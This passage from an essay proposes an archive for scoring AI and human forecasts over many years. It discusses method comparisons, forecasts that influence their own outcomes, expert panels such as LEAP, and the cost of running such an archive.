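Testing a method gives clearer evidence, because the center can run the same model with and without it. Bosse and colleagues made this comparison on 500 questions. When GPT-5 first researched and answered three to five smaller questions related to each main one, Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The version with smaller questions scored better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data. But GPT-5 did the extra research two days after the original research, so newer information may explain part of the gain.

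A center could repeat such a comparison every year with the newest model, for instance by training one copy with recursive forecasting and another without it. If the method had no effect, the copy trained with it would win at least nine of ten independent yearly comparisons only about 1% of the time. Ten-year forecasts made in successive years wouldn't give independent results because the periods they cover overlap, but three-month forecasts could provide ten nearly separate comparisons.

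An archive should keep the research behind its forecasts along with the forecasts themselves. Bosse and colleagues saved the research that GPT-5 had collected, which let them test a model released weeks later on the same information. The archive should also keep every individual forecast. For a study of long-range accuracy, Rethink Priorities found the small site PredictionBook more useful than Metaculus, partly because PredictionBook showed each forecast separately, while Metaculus showed only the community's combined forecast.

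### People react to forecasts

Unlike earthquake forecasts, epidemic forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. Forecasts of Covid-19 in early 2020 led some local governments to impose lockdowns. If a model correctly forecasts 100,000 cases if nobody acts, and that forecast prompts a lockdown that holds the number to 20,000, the forecast will score badly against the actual count.

The center could keep forecasts secret until the deadline and publish only their cryptographic hashes, so that anyone could later confirm that nobody had changed them. This protects the test, but nobody can use the forecasts to make decisions in the meantime. As a compromise, the center could publish a random half of them. If the gap between how often events were forecast to happen and how often they did happen differed between the published and sealed halves, publication probably affected the outcomes. With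 1,000 questions and a typical Brier score of 0.15, the center would probably miss an average effect smaller than about seven percentage points. It could also miss effects that cancel out, such as when some forecasts prevent epidemics and others cause bank runs.

### Small events may say little about large ones

Most social questions have no equivalent of the Gutenberg–Richter law. A good forecast of how many protests a country will have doesn't imply a good forecast of whether it will have a revolution.

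A center could ask about the same kind of harm at several sizes, such as cyberattacks that cost at least $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. It could score the forecasts of smaller attacks sooner. LEAP's ninth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included questions about both a smaller AI disaster and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. If forecasters were badly wrong about the smaller events, we should trust their forecasts of the larger ones less. Accurate forecasts of the smaller events would support the larger forecasts only to the extent that both sizes of event have the same causes, and a catastrophe might well have causes that smaller events lack.

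### What expert panels can add

LEAP surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. Its eighth survey was the first to repeat a question from the original survey, about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Repeating questions lets researchers run the martingale test on the panelists' revisions. The panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, so researchers can later see why a forecast went wrong. Murphy and colleagues analyzed material containing 1.7 million words of these explanations.

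Early results on AI progress favor the experts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. But one fast-moving trend affected nearly all of these forecasts, so these results don't establish which group will be right about 2040.

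A panel such as LEAP can provide human forecasts to compare with AI forecasts. But LEAP is due to end long before its 2040 questions resolve, so someone else will have to keep the forecasts and score them.

### Is it worth building?

The first objection is cost. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs both ForecastBench and LEAP, received grants of about $6.3 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. Ten years at that rate would cost about $21 million. The funding would also have to last the whole ten years, and Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, closed its dedicated forecasting fund in March 2026, though it still supports some forecasting work through other programs.

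The results would also come too late for many decisions. Governments and companies are deciding now how to regulate and deploy AI, but the center's first ten-year scores wouldn't arrive until 2037. Even good results may have little influence, a complaint Schoenberg and Schorlemmer made about CSEP's effect on hazard maps. A developer could advertise a good score and ignore a bad one, unless customers or regulators had agreed beforehand to act on the score.

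These objections are serious for a large institution but weaker for a small archive. Checking all 1,000 answers by hand would take about 217 hours, and storing the forecasts would cost almost nothing. The three-month and two-year results would arrive while the developers were still active and perhaps some of their methods were still in use. An archive could also build on the public datasets the Forecasting Research Institute maintains by adding questions about rare events and saving what each system read before it answered.
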